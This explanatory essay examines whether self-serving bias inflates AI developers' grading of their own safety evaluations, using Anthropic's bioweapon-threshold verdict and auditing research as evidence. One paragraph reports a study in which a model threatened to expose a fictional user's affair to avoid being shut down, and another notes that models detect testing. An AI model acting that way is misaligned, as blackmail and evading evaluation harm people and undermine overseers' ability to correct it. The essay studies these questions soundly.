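# Self-serving bias and how frontier AI developers grade their own safety evaluations

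## How AI developers test their own models, and what self-serving bias means

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, test their models for danger before releasing them. For example, they check whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. The company that built the model does most of this testing itself. Its staff choose and run the tests, interpret the results and write the published account, and its executives decide on the release. The testing is therefore a form of self-assessment. Psychologists have found over several decades that people often judge themselves too favourably, and they call one form of this tendency self-serving bias. Whether it also affects developers' safety testing is disputed.

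### One evaluation from start to finish

A safety evaluation is any test that a developer uses to judge whether a model is safe to use or release. A dangerous-capability evaluation is a safety evaluation that checks whether the model can do harmful things. Anthropic, an American company, released Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026) describes several dangerous-capability evaluations in detail, most of which Anthropic ran itself.

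Developers begin by naming a threat to test for. Anthropic, like other frontier developers, has a safety framework, which is a published policy on which dangers it tests for, its thresholds (the levels of capability at which it has said it will add safeguards or hold back) and what follows when a model crosses one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold, called CB-2, concerns new kinds of chemical and biological weapons that could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. A model reaches it if a team with millions of dollars could use the model in place of one of the world's leading specialists, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, and take a weapon from design to use. Anthropic chooses the wording of its thresholds, and it changed this one in 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold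 used to cover models that could "significantly help" people seeking such weapons.

Next, the company picks its tests. No single test can show whether a model replaces a world-leading specialist, so Anthropic combined several. Experts in biological and chemical defence tried to plan attacks with the model's help, an exercise known as red teaming, and rated how much it had helped on a scale from 0 to 4. In a tabletop exercise, five biologists and specialists in using language models had 16 hours to devise a defence for a crop against an engineered fungus. Two automated tests, which Anthropic ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics, measured the model's skill at biological design. In one, the model receives a set of RNA sequences, each with a laboratory measurement, but isn't told what the measurements mean. It has to predict the measurements for other sequences and then design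 new sequences with the highest measurements possible.

The next step is elicitation, the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance through prompts, tools, training or computing time. For the RNA test, Anthropic gave the model two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and up to one million tokens (the word fragments that models process), and ran eight attempts. In a second version, it gave the model 24 hours, two million tokens and the graded reports of eight earlier attempts by an older model to learn from. People in the red teaming and the tabletop exercise mostly worked with an earlier copy of the model without its safeguards, because a model that declines to answer looks weaker than it is.

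Dyno had already given the RNA task to 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology, and Anthropic compared the model with them. Anthropic counts a model's capability as notable if the model's average score beats three quarters of those people, and it has a higher benchmark for beating the best of them. Mythos 5.1 passed the lower benchmark on both design and prediction. On prediction it also beat the 90th-percentile human, and one of its eight attempts beat the best human. The results from the exercises with people were more mixed. Biology experts gave the model a median of 2 out of 4, which on Anthropic's scale means it saves an expert meaningful time. Two chemists rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, the score for insight comparable to a world-leading expert's. In the tabletop exercise, the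 strongest team of generalists outscored a team with a plant-disease specialist on every measure, and seven of the nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

The developer then has to compare these results with the threshold and reach a verdict. Anthropic concluded, mostly from the red teaming, that Mythos 5.1 does not cross CB-2. The model rarely produced ideas that the reviewers thought were new. It went along with weak plans until someone challenged it, sometimes misstated the findings of earlier studies, and gave figures for yields and doses that turned out to be guesses. Anthropic wrote that it held this judgement "with some uncertainty".

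Anthropic then released the model to the public as Claude Fable 5.1, with filters that block risky requests in biology and cybersecurity. Only vetted people and organisations got direct access to the less restricted Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also kept the wider biology safeguards it had put on the previous model, Mythos 5, although it had itself judged that neither model crossed the threshold.

Anthropic publishes two kinds of report. A system card comes out with each release and covers one model. A risk report comes out every three to six months, covers all the company's models together, and has to explain why the company believes the benefits justify the risks. Anthropic's own experts draft the risk report, and its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate. The longest argument in Anthropic's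 *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, concerns models that might act against their developer's wishes. It consists of eight numbered claims, each with its own evidence.

### Scores and verdicts

A score is the number a test produces. A verdict is the developer's conclusion from its scores and other evidence, such as "the risk is very low". On the RNA test, Mythos 5.1 scored higher than nine tenths of a group of highly skilled people. Anthropic's verdict was that the model cannot replace a world-leading specialist. The two are compatible, since designing sequences is only one part of making a weapon, and Anthropic describes the test as an early indicator, "necessary but insufficient". No score on this test, however high, would therefore have been enough to show that the model can replace such a specialist.

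Anthropic admits in its policy that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. In June 2026 it described its CB-2 verdict on Mythos 5 as "a much less clear judgment" than the ones on earlier models. The next version, Mythos 5.2, appeared in November with modestly better results again, and the verdict stayed the same. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with that verdict but asked what higher number would have changed it.

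*Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside review posted on the forum LessWrong, also supports the verdict on Mythos 5.1 on the public evidence, but criticizes its heavy reliance on the opinions of a small number of experts. A verdict that rests on judgement can still be reasonable, but it is much harder to check than a test result. Someone with the same sequences and computing budget could rerun the RNA test and expect a similar number. To reproduce the verdict, they would need the experts' impressions and an agreed way to weigh those impressions against the scores.

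### What self-serving bias means

Shepperd, Malone and Sweeny (2008), in *Exploring Causes of the Self-serving Bias*, define self-serving bias in its narrow sense as taking personal responsibility for desirable outcomes and blaming undesirable ones on external causes. For example, a worker credits a promotion to skill but blames a missed promotion on an unfair boss. Drivers blame accidents on the weather or other drivers, and credit near misses to their own alertness.

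In the wider sense, self-serving bias is any tendency, usually unnoticed, to judge evidence in one's own favour. This includes inflated self-assessment. Shepperd and colleagues note that most people think they are more intelligent and more socially skilled than the average person. The wider sense matters more for safety testing because a developer has to say whether its model is safe or dangerous, but seldom has to explain why it turned out that way.

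Researchers measure inflated self-assessment with two statistics that are easy to confuse. The effect size d is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations (a unit for how widely individuals differ). By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The correlation r, which ranges from −1 to 1, measures how closely two measures rise and fall together. If everyone in a group overrated their own work by the same large amount, r between their ratings and their real performance would be 1, but d would still be large.

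Bias is also easy to confuse with related problems. Suppose a developer tests a new model on questions about dangerous viruses, allowing one attempt per question and little computing time. The model scores just under the benchmark, which is the better result on this kind of test, and the company announces that the risk is very low. A month later, an outside reviewer allows more attempts and more time, and the model scores far above the benchmark.

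Perhaps the team knew that more time would raise the score and didn't say so. That would be strategic misreporting, which means knowingly reporting something more favourable than one believes. Or perhaps a software fault cut off the model's longer answers and nobody noticed. That would be an honest error, because the fault had nothing to do with the result anyone wanted. A third possibility is self-serving bias, in which the team accepted the low score because it seemed plausible, but would have checked the grading for mistakes if the score had been high. Everyone on the team would then believe the verdict, even though it was skewed towards the result they wanted.

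In every one of these versions, the company earns money once the model is on sale, and the testers may own shares in the company. The testers have a conflict of interest because they gain from one outcome of a judgement that ought to be impartial. This conflict comes from their position, however they behave, and they would have it even if their score had been correct.

An investigator can rarely tell from a single published verdict which of these happened. A long series of verdicts might help, since errors unrelated to anyone's wishes should not keep favouring the developer. It is still an imperfect guide in AI testing, because the most common faults, such as a broken tool or an answer cut short, probably lower a model's score and so make it look safer. A series that favours the developer could also come from either bias or misreporting. To tell those two apart, the investigator would need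 evidence of what the testers believed at the time, such as their internal messages.

### Motive or ordinary reasoning

Psychologists argued for years about what causes the bias. Some held that people bend their explanations because they want to think well of themselves or have others think well of them. Dale Miller and Michael Ross (1975), in *Self-serving Biases in the Attribution of Causality*, replied that ordinary reasoning could produce much of the same pattern without that motive. People generally expect to succeed and act so as to succeed, so when they do, they look no further for the cause. When they fail, they are surprised, and they take the effort they put in as evidence that the cause lay elsewhere.

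There is evidence for both motives and expectations as causes of the bias. Shepperd and colleagues describe a 1976 experiment in which people explained their test results in a more self-serving way when the experimenter had called the test well established rather than new and unproven. Results on the established test mattered more to their self-worth, so the bias grew as one would expect if a motive drives it. Other findings support the role of expectations. Several early studies found the bias more often in men than in women, but they used tasks, such as darts, at which men expected to do well. When researchers chose tasks at which women expected to excel, women showed more of the bias than men.

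By 2008 the field had largely stopped treating these explanations as rivals, and Shepperd and colleagues call the choice between them a false dichotomy. The clearest case for their view is an idea they take from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people like a conclusion, they ask whether the evidence means they *can* believe it, and adequate support is enough; when they dislike it, they ask whether they *must* believe it, and almost any gap in the evidence is reason enough not to. Shepperd and colleagues argue that only a motive could explain such different standards. But once the standards are in place, people search the evidence sincerely, and the search feels objective to them. Some self-serving explanations are calculated attempts to impress an audience, but Shepperd and colleagues judge that many are neither deliberate nor conscious.

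Anthropic's CB-2 verdict could reflect a double standard. The automated scores were high, but the company looked beyond them and found reasons why the model still fell short. Careful testers with no stake in the result might have done the same, because the automated tests cover so little of a weapons project. It would be easier to tell which explanation is right if readers knew how hard the same people would have looked for hidden strengths had the scores been low, but readers cannot learn that from the published verdict.

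The right remedy also depends on what causes the bias. If motive alone caused it, the remedy would be to change what the judge stands to gain, or to find another judge. If expectations alone caused it, a new judge who shared the developer's expectations and saw the same selection of evidence would make much the same mistake, so the remedy would be a change in procedure, such as deliberately testing the unwelcome hypothesis or deciding in advance how much evidence will be enough. Shepperd and colleagues believe that both are at work, in which case either remedy alone would probably leave some of the bias in place. Penalties for false statements would help even less, because they deter people who know their reports are wrong, and people with this bias mostly do not.

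## Three views on whether the bias carries over to AI developers

None of the research described so far involved AI companies, so applying it to their safety evaluations is a prediction, which can take three forms. The most modest is that developers' verdicts lean in their own favour, so that they call a dangerous model safe more often than they call a safe model dangerous. A more specific prediction is that the verdicts lean most where testers are freest to interpret the evidence. Anthropic's score on the RNA test would then be about right, and any bias would show up in the CB-2 verdict. The most ambitious prediction is that remedies for the bias will work or fail with developers just as they do with other people.

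One can accept the modest prediction and reject the ambitious one. A company that knowingly misreported its results would also favour itself. The threat of a fine might stop that, but it would not stop a bias the company hadn't noticed.

### The case for expecting kind grading

The best-developed argument for this view is about accountants. American law requires companies with publicly traded shares to have an outside auditor check their accounts. In the 1990s, the company's managers chose the auditor, paid the fee and could end the contract. Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein (1997), in *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence*, argued that even honest auditors cannot stay objective under this arrangement. One of their examples is Phar-Mor, an American chain of discount drugstores whose auditors failed to detect $985 million in overstated earnings over three years. Bazerman and colleagues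 thought auditors very rarely colluded with their clients on purpose, although critics of the profession suspected neglect or corruption in such cases.

Bazerman and colleagues' central premise is that bias usually enters while people are still weighing the evidence, and that they don't notice it. The profession's code of ethics, however, tells auditors not to "knowingly misrepresent facts", as if they first reached a fair judgement and were then tempted to misreport it. Bazerman and colleagues rely on experiments in which people took the side of the plaintiff or the defendant in a lawsuit over a road accident. Everyone read the same documents and privately predicted how much a judge would award. Plaintiffs predicted substantially more than defendants, although the prediction could not affect the award. Paying people for accurate predictions made no measurable difference. But when people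 learned which side they were on only after reading the documents, the gap shrank a lot. This suggests that having a side changes how people read evidence, as well as what they later say about it.

Bazerman and colleagues then argue that an auditor's position makes the bias worse:

- The investors who would lose money are strangers, while the auditor knows the client's staff.
- A critical report costs the auditor something straight away, whereas the harm from a lenient one comes later.
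- A client's accounts tend to get worse gradually, so the auditor gets used to small problems.
- Accounting standards are often vague enough to support a convenient answer.
- People are good at persuading themselves that the convenient answer is the accurate one.

Most of this has a close counterpart in AI. The victims of a misused model would mostly be strangers, while a delayed launch would disappoint colleagues immediately. New models can also arrive in small steps, as when Mythos 5.2 did only modestly better than Mythos 5.1, and there may never be an obvious moment in a series of such steps to change the verdict. The comparison is weakest for the victims, because a pandemic could also kill the testers and their families.

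The other part of the case is that a developer is in a worse position than an auditor because it checks its own work. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, which proposes outside audits of developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) compare the present arrangement to companies "checking their own homework". They distrust it because developers may not fully understand the risks of their own systems, and close-knit teams tend to suppress doubts. Developers also have to decide whether a model is too risky to release while they compete on speed and market position, which Brundage and colleagues call a structural conflict of interest. They say this conflict includes pressure on safety teams to test less or sign off early. Their argument doesn't depend on unconscious bias, because ignorance and open pressure from managers would be enough to make self-checking unreliable.

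One psychological finding suggests that self-assessment might be safer than outside auditing in one respect. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) reports that people are more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves. Auditors approve accounts that their clients have drawn up, while a developer's testers have to write the verdict themselves, which might make them more careful. But this would not protect the whole process, because at Anthropic experts draft the risk report and two senior people then decide whether it is adequate.

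### The case for expecting accurate grading

People who expect little inflation can point out that software marks many of the tests, so a tester who hopes for a low score cannot influence the marking. This is a good reason to trust the marking, but a high mark still needs interpreting. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* shows that models now clearly beat human experts on most of the published multiple-choice tests of dangerous biological knowledge, and come close to full marks. Some of the questions are more like a science quiz than laboratory work, so full marks do not show whether a model could help make a weapon.

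A second reason for trust is that outsiders can repeat some of the tests after a model is released. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, publishes its own evaluations, only some in partnership with developers. According to *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem*, Epoch AI and the testing firm Artificial Analysis rerun openly available tests after release, although people cite other figures more often. A developer that expects a rerun has good reason to report accurate results. This incentive is weaker for dangerous-capability evaluations, because some use private questions or a copy of the model without its safeguards, neither of which is available to the public. Developers can also limit what outsiders publish about pre-release versions. Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that OpenAI lets evaluators publish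 independent tests of a released model without its approval, but must approve anything based on pre-release testing.

The third reason is that a false assurance is expensive once exposed. Economists made this argument about auditors in *An Economic Analysis of Auditor Independence* (Antle, Griffin and colleagues, 1997), the same year that Bazerman and colleagues declared independence impossible. They wrote it for the American accountants' professional institute, which had a stake in the answer. They noted that the six largest accounting firms had spent more than $1 billion on judgments, settlements and legal defence in 1993 alone. The same firms earned over $6 billion from audits in 1996, and a firm that lost its reputation for independence with one client would risk its income from all the others. Similarly, a developer caught giving a false assurance about one model could lose customers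 for all its models.

Moore and colleagues doubt that this is enough. A lawsuit is distant and may never come, while the reward for pleasing a client is immediate. The firm's interests also differ from those of its employees, whose careers may depend on a single client. Internal checks might catch even an unconscious bias, but a firm's leaders can overrule them. Arthur Andersen, the auditor of the energy company Enron, had an internal group to hold its auditors to high standards. The firm's leaders overruled the group's recommendations on Enron, which later collapsed in an accounting scandal.

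Antle and colleagues trust auditors partly because auditors don't much care whether a client earned $1 billion or $2 billion, as long as the figure is right. Managers do care, and Antle and colleagues accept that this may outweigh managers' interest in accuracy. An AI developer that tests its own model is in the manager's position, so the economists' argument supports outside auditing better than it supports self-assessment.

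Some evidence supports trusting companies that report on themselves. Managers have reputations to protect, and investors charge more for capital when a company's information is poor. Before the law required audits, 94% of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange published audited accounts. Some AI developers have also invited scrutiny. After incidents during cybersecurity tests of its models, Anthropic published two recurring faults it had found in the models' behaviour, one of them biased reasoning. It also agreed to let METR investigate, with wide access to records and to employees, who may share confidential information. A company that always graded itself kindly would be unlikely to do this. However, being frank about an incident may be easier than reaching a verdict that would stop a launch.

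### The case for other causes

On the third view, developers' safety reports have serious weaknesses, but these come mainly from something other than self-serving bias. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Zach Stein-Perlman (2025) criticized the companies' tests and reasoning without blaming self-serving bias. For example, OpenAI gave its model o3 four biology tests, and the model matched or substantially outperformed human experts on three of them. OpenAI concluded that its models were close to its high-risk threshold but had not crossed it, and didn't say what result would have changed its mind. Stein-Perlman found similar gaps in reports by Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and thought all three companies put too little effort into elicitation.

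One alternative explanation is that developers slant their reports deliberately, because favourable reports help them compete for customers and investors. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, made an early form of this charge in *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, writing that leading AI companies mislead consumers, journalists and each other. His examples were about general performance, where a company gains from a high score, whereas on a dangerous-capability evaluation it gains from a low one. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Stein-Perlman's post asked why companies would ever report more than benefits them.

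Changes to safety policies may be better evidence of strategy than test results are, because a company rewrites its policies deliberately. Here & Now's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026) reported that, according to an outside review, the leading companies had quietly backed away from some of their safety protocols. But the people who rewrite a policy may sincerely believe that the old rule was too strict, and a self-serving bias could have contributed to that belief.

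Researchers who study large construction projects have had a similar argument about why these projects cost more than their promoters forecast. Bent Flyvbjerg blames either over-optimism or deliberate underestimates meant to win funding, and TransportXtra's *Academics clash on causes of transport cost overruns* describes a dispute over his account. Checking whether forecasts improve with experience could help tell the two causes apart. Sincere optimists ought to learn from projects that run over budget, while people who win contracts with low forecasts have no reason to change. The same test would be hard to apply to AI, because safety evaluations have no equivalent of a project's final cost to be checked against. If a model never helps anyone build a weapon, it may have been safe, or it may never have been used by someone who wanted to build one.

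The other alternative is that the science of evaluation is immature, so even careful and impartial testers get poor results. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report by the UK government's AI Security Institute on tests of whether models secretly misbehave. The institute found that many of these tests relied on anecdotes and lacked hypotheses or control conditions. It compared them to 1970s studies in which researchers, excited by the idea of talking to apes, read too much into chimpanzees' signing. Oxford researcher Harry Mayne and colleagues reviewed 445 AI evaluations of many kinds and found that papers often claimed more than their evidence supported.

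Some of these errors exaggerated the danger, although a company selling a model has an interest in playing it down. In one Anthropic study, a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. Much of the press coverage left out that the researchers had kept closing off the model's other options until blackmail looked like its best choice. This counts against the idea that developers' staff always play down risk. But a researcher's own interest isn't obvious. Mayne told Transformer that people in AI safety talk about using frightening demonstrations to win over policy makers and get more funding. An alarming study can help its researchers' careers, even if the company would lose a product when the verdict on releasing it is alarming.

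Outside testers also struggle, as we would expect if the tests are the problem. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that some had only days to study a model, down from weeks, and that they often shared a single connection with strict usage limits. Models have also become better at detecting when they are being tested. One testing company needed details of serious, unpublished software flaws to build a harder cybersecurity test, and a single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000. But Chan told Axios that developers give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side", and he thought this led to the short deadlines and limited access. If he is right, the outsiders' poor results are partly due to the developers' control over testing.

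### What would tell the views apart

These explanations are hard to tell apart by reading what developers publish. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, asked whether one system card would have looked any different if the model had been deceptive and the company had wrongly believed its checks were good enough. A change in one of Google DeepMind's scores is just as ambiguous. Stein-Perlman recounts that the company first scored a model at about 0.15 on a test of AI research skills, giving it one attempt per task, and later recalculated the score with several attempts and got about 0.72. Perhaps nobody had questioned the first method because the low result was welcome. But there may have been no agreed number of attempts, and the developer corrected the figure itself.

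The explanations do lead to different expectations about evidence that outsiders seldom see.

| | Unnoticed bias | Accurate grading | Deliberate strategy | Immature science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of errors | Mostly in the developer's favour | Small, in either direction | Mostly in the developer's favour | Either direction, depending on the faults in the test |
| Where errors are largest | Where the evidence is most open to interpretation | Nowhere large | Where exposure is least likely | Where the methods are newest |
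| What testers believe privately | The published verdict | The published verdict | Something less favourable | That they are unsure |
| An outsider with the same access | Finds more risk | Agrees | Finds more risk | Is just as unsure |
| Effect of heavier penalties | Small | Small, as reports are already accurate | Fewer false reports | Small |

Bias and strategy are the hardest to tell apart, because the most ambiguous evidence is often also the least public. The useful cases are those where the evidence is ambiguous or private, but not both. If a company keeps the result of a machine-marked test private and describes it in one sentence, it could easily distort that description on purpose, but an unnoticed bias would have little effect because the result leaves little to misread. If a company publishes all its evidence for a difficult verdict, outsiders could expose deliberate distortion,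 so a company acting strategically would be careful, but a sincere bias would remain.

Internal messages would also help, though mainly to prove that developers deliberately skewed their verdicts. In 2000 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, held hearings on auditors who also sold consulting to their clients. Commissioners looked for an email or memo that would prove corruption. The industry replied that there was no evidence that consulting work had spoiled a single audit. Moore and colleagues answer that people with an unconscious bias would never write such a memo, and that blaming one bad audit on a conflict of interest is nearly as hard as blaming one smoker's cancer on smoking. Their reply is fair, but it means that a lack of incriminating emails is consistent with both biased and accurate testers. Telling them apart would require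 comparing many of their verdicts with the conclusions that people without a stake draw from the same evidence.

### Four points of dispute

The first disagreement is about how much room for judgement the tests leave. Those who expect accurate grading point to machine-marked scores. Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore argued in 2002 that very little ambiguity is enough to bias judgements, and doubted that stricter accounting standards would help much, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. There is more ambiguity than that in AI. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and didn't make clear who decides.

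People also disagree about whether expertise and a sense of duty remove the bias. An accountants' representative told the SEC in 2000 that its members would never let their own finances influence them. Moore and colleagues reply that professionals are prone to the same biases as everyone else. Accounting Today's *Paper's findings not new to profession* describes an experiment in which auditors were 30% more likely to approve a company's figures when they imagined that the company had hired them. But safety testers may have different motives from auditors, and someone who took the job out of fear of AI might be inclined to find danger.

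Outside checks are a third point of dispute, because each side can cite the same findings. Anthropic reports that two reviews of an early risk report agreed with its assessment of the level of risk but raised doubts about some of the arguments and evidence. METR (2026) found weak reasoning in several places in a later report on the model Claude Opus 4.6. Agreement on the level of risk suggests accurate grading. One would expect weak arguments for a welcome conclusion from self-serving bias, but also from people writing a new kind of document without settled standards.

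Finally, they disagree about whether another judge would do better. Max Bazerman and George Loewenstein told the SEC in *The Challenge of Auditor Independence* that training and tougher sanctions would not work, and that the only solution was to eliminate the conflicts of interest. Hiring an outsider does not by itself eliminate them, since the auditors Bazerman and Loewenstein were criticizing were outsiders. Huo (2026), in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, reports similar doubts about the independence of AI evaluators. Evaluators may also have biases unrelated to money. Critics have attacked some for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, as Curi (2026) notes in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. If developers already grade accurately, a new judge would mostly add public confidence. If they misreport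 on purpose, an outsider would help only if the developer could not control what the outsider sees and publishes. If the main problem is immature science, better tests would help more than a new judge, who would have to use the same poor tests.

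## When people overrate their own work

The argument that developers grade themselves too kindly assumes that people in general do. Psychologists have tested this in thousands of studies and pooled the results in meta-analyses. Their estimates of the bias range from small to very large, partly because researchers asked people to do quite different things. When people graded their own work or job performance and someone else graded the same thing, they inflated their grades by a fairly small amount on average.

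### Explaining success and failure

The largest estimate is for self-serving bias in the narrow sense. Mezulis, Abramson and colleagues (2004), in *Is There a Universal Positivity Bias in Attributions?*, pooled 266 studies with 503 separate results. People gave more internal, lasting and general causes for good events than for bad ones. For example, a student might attribute a good mark to being clever and a bad one to an unusually hard paper. The average difference was d = 0.96, a large effect. It was 1.05 in American samples, 0.30 in Asian ones and 0.21 among people with depression.

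The bias also appears when the outcomes are real and public. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of self-serving attribution biases in the competitive context* (Allen, Robson and colleagues, 2019) combined 69 studies of athletes explaining their results. The effect size was 0.62 for individual results and 0.63 for team results, where athletes credited wins to the team and blamed losses on things outside it. So people make excuses for their group about as readily as for themselves. Allen and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured striking results, so the true figures may be somewhat lower.

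People can show self-serving bias without overrating their work. For example, a student can blame the exam for a bad mark and still report the mark correctly.

### Rating oneself above average

Other studies ask people to compare themselves with an average peer. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) pooled 291 samples with more than 950,000 people and found an average effect of 0.78, measured with a variant of d. For example, if people rate their honesty from 1 to 7, where 4 means "about the same as the average person", the effect is the average rating minus 4, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.78 means that about 78% of people rate themselves above the midpoint.

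The figure is a weaker measure of how far above 4 people rate themselves. If nearly everyone chose a rating slightly above 4, the ratings would hardly vary, and the effect would be large even though each person claimed only a small advantage.

The effect also depends heavily on what people rate. It was 0.89 for personality traits such as kindness and 0.51 for abilities. Zell and colleagues then tested how these results would change if journals had strongly favoured findings that people overrate themselves. Under their harshest assumption, the overall effect fell to 0.50, but the effect for abilities almost disappeared, at 0.09. The evidence that people overrate their abilities is therefore weaker than the headline figure suggests.

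Most people seem to believe the ratings they give themselves. Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which people who thought they were above average were willing to bet money on beating others in an objective test. The effect was almost identical in college students (0.77) and everyone else (0.78), so it isn't limited to the students psychologists often study.

### Grading one's own work

The closest parallel to a company testing its own product is a person grading their own work when someone else grades it too. *Self-Other Agreement in Job Performance Ratings* (Heidemeier and Moser, 2009) compared employees' ratings of their own job performance with their supervisors' ratings. Across 89 Western samples of about 35,000 people in total, employees rated themselves higher than their supervisors did (d = 0.32), so the average self-rating was higher than roughly 63% of the supervisors' ratings.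 Some of the gap may come from supervisors rating too harshly, since they see only part of the work and have their own preferences.

In *How Accurate Are Our Students?*, León, Panadero and García-Martínez (2023) reviewed 160 articles in which students and an expert, usually their teacher, both marked the students' work. The students' marks were higher by about 0.21 standard deviations, a small effect. A bias of this size would seldom give clearly bad work a good mark, but it could change the result in a borderline case.

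These averages cover very different situations, and León and colleagues warn that results varied a lot from study to study. Inflation could be large in some settings and absent in others.

### Why a low correlation is not inflation

Other studies test whether the people who rate themselves highest also perform best. *Do People Have Insight Into Their Abilities?* (Zell and Krizan, 2014) combined 22 meta-analyses covering areas from school grades to sport and medical skills. The average correlation between self-rating and measured performance was r = .29. If both follow a bell curve and you pick two people at random, the one with the higher self-rating will be the better performer about 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

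A correlation can't show that people overrate themselves, though writers sometimes cite such figures as proof. Suppose four people score 40, 50, 60 and 70 on a test and guess that they scored 60, 40, 70 and 50. The correlation is zero because the guesses don't help predict who did better. But the average guess and the average score are both 55, so the group as a whole didn't overrate itself. Zell and Krizan make the same point about their own data, noting that people with poor insight could be overrating themselves, underrating themselves or doing both. Based on other research, they think overrating is more common.

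Two of the meta-analyses measured both how generously people rated their own work and how closely those ratings matched someone else's. Employees' self-ratings correlated only weakly with their supervisors' ratings (r = .22), while students' self-marks correlated more strongly with their teachers' marks (about .44). Students were therefore better than employees at telling good work from bad. They were also slightly less generous to themselves.

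### Vague criteria

The vagueness of a trait is the best-supported cause of inflated self-ratings. In 1989 David Dunning, Judith Meyerowitz and Amy Holzberg found that the more kinds of behaviour a trait could describe, the more favourably people rated themselves on it. They proposed that people define an ambiguous trait in whatever way suits them. Zell and Krizan give the example of athleticism, which a good swimmer can define by swimming and a good runner by running. Both can then sincerely believe they are more athletic than most people.

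Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) also report that people inflated their ratings of themselves when they could decide what counts as competence, but showed no discernible bias when the criteria were clear. They mention a survey in which 94% of college professors said their work was above average. Teaching, research and helping students can all count as good work, and a professor may give most weight to whichever goes best.

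In *Is overconfidence a motivated bias?*, Logg, Haran and Moore (2018) report three experiments that changed the criteria for judging a trait but kept the trait the same. The wish to look good raised people's ratings when the standard was vague, but a more specific standard or a clearer definition of the trait reduced or removed the bias. These experiments are the best evidence against the explanation that people simply have stronger feelings about vague traits such as kindness than about clear ones such as typing speed. Logg and colleagues conclude that earlier researchers may have exaggerated the role of motivation because they so often asked about vague traits.

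Research on language learners also fits this pattern, although it measures how closely self-ratings correlate with performance. *A meta-analysis of self-assessment and language performance in language testing and assessment* covers 67 studies and more than 68,500 people. The average correlation was .466, well above the average across all fields, and it depended on whether learners had criteria to rate themselves by and on the form of those criteria. Zell and Krizan suggest that self-ratings are unusually accurate in languages because the skill is concrete and feedback is constant. Nonverbal skills such as spotting a liar are at the other extreme, with a correlation of .09, and people rarely find out whether they spotted a liar correctly.

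Subjective scoring might have a similar effect, but the evidence is limited. In Zell and Krizan's data, self-ratings correlated at .30 with objective measures, such as the number of correct answers, and at .22 with judgements by people such as supervisors. Supervisors make mistakes and disagree with one another, which alone would lower the correlation even if employees judged themselves equally well in both cases. The comparison also rests on only four meta-analyses of each kind.

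### Unfamiliar and complex tasks

People judge their own performance slightly more accurately on familiar tasks. The correlation between self-ratings and performance was .32 for familiar tasks and .26 for unfamiliar ones, and .32 for simple tasks and about .20 for complex ones. Zell and Krizan had only two meta-analyses for each comparison and did not test whether the differences were larger than chance would produce. A lower correlation could also mean that people overrate and underrate themselves more.

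León and colleagues measured overestimation directly, so their results are more useful here. Students overestimated their marks less when they knew the subject better, had more practice at assessing themselves or received feedback. An older meta-analysis, Falchikov and Boud's *Student self-assessment in higher education* (1989), found that students in advanced courses seemed more accurate. But León and colleagues found that school pupils overestimated their marks less than university students did, so more education doesn't always bring better self-assessment.

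Self-ratings made after a test were hardly more accurate than those made before it (.29 against .27). Zell and Krizan think this may be because people's existing views of themselves affect how a test feels. People who think they are bad at something find it harder than others of equal ability do, and then take the difficulty as confirmation that they are bad at it.

### Threat and stakes

The 1976 experiment described earlier, in which people were more self-serving about a well-established test than about an unproven one, is typical. *Self-Threat Magnifies the Self-Serving Bias* (Campbell and Sedikides, 1999) reviewed experiments on 14 factors, including the importance of the task, the person's status and how self-focused they were. For each factor, Campbell and Sedikides decided which condition was more threatening to a person's self-image, and they found more self-serving explanations under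 greater threat. Treating such different factors as forms of threat is an interpretation, but it predicted the results well.

That review covered explanations, and there is less evidence about self-ratings. Zell and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had received negative feedback about their intelligence rated themselves further above average than people who had received none. A wish to feel good would explain this, but so would a wish for consistency. People who already think they are clever may look for evidence to defend that view against feedback that contradicts it, and people with an unflattering view of themselves might defend it in the same way.

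People have more reason to want a good rating on traits that matter to them, and Zell and colleagues report that people place themselves further above average on traits they consider important. People who will lose money by being wrong have a reason to be accurate, but Zell and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people for unbiased predictions of their own performance did not eliminate the inflation. Payment also failed to help in the lawsuit experiments. León and colleagues examined incentives too, but do not name them among the conditions that reduced overestimation. They did find less overestimation when the assessment had a purpose other than helping students learn, which might mean that students are more careful when a mark counts.

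People also adjust their self-assessments to the confidence of those around them, as Cheng, Anderson and colleagues found in six studies. Strangers paired at random became similarly overconfident about how well they ranked. Seeing overconfident peers made people more overconfident, and the effect carried over to other tasks and lasted for days. Colleagues may therefore be a poor check on one another, even when nobody applies pressure.

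### Hard tasks
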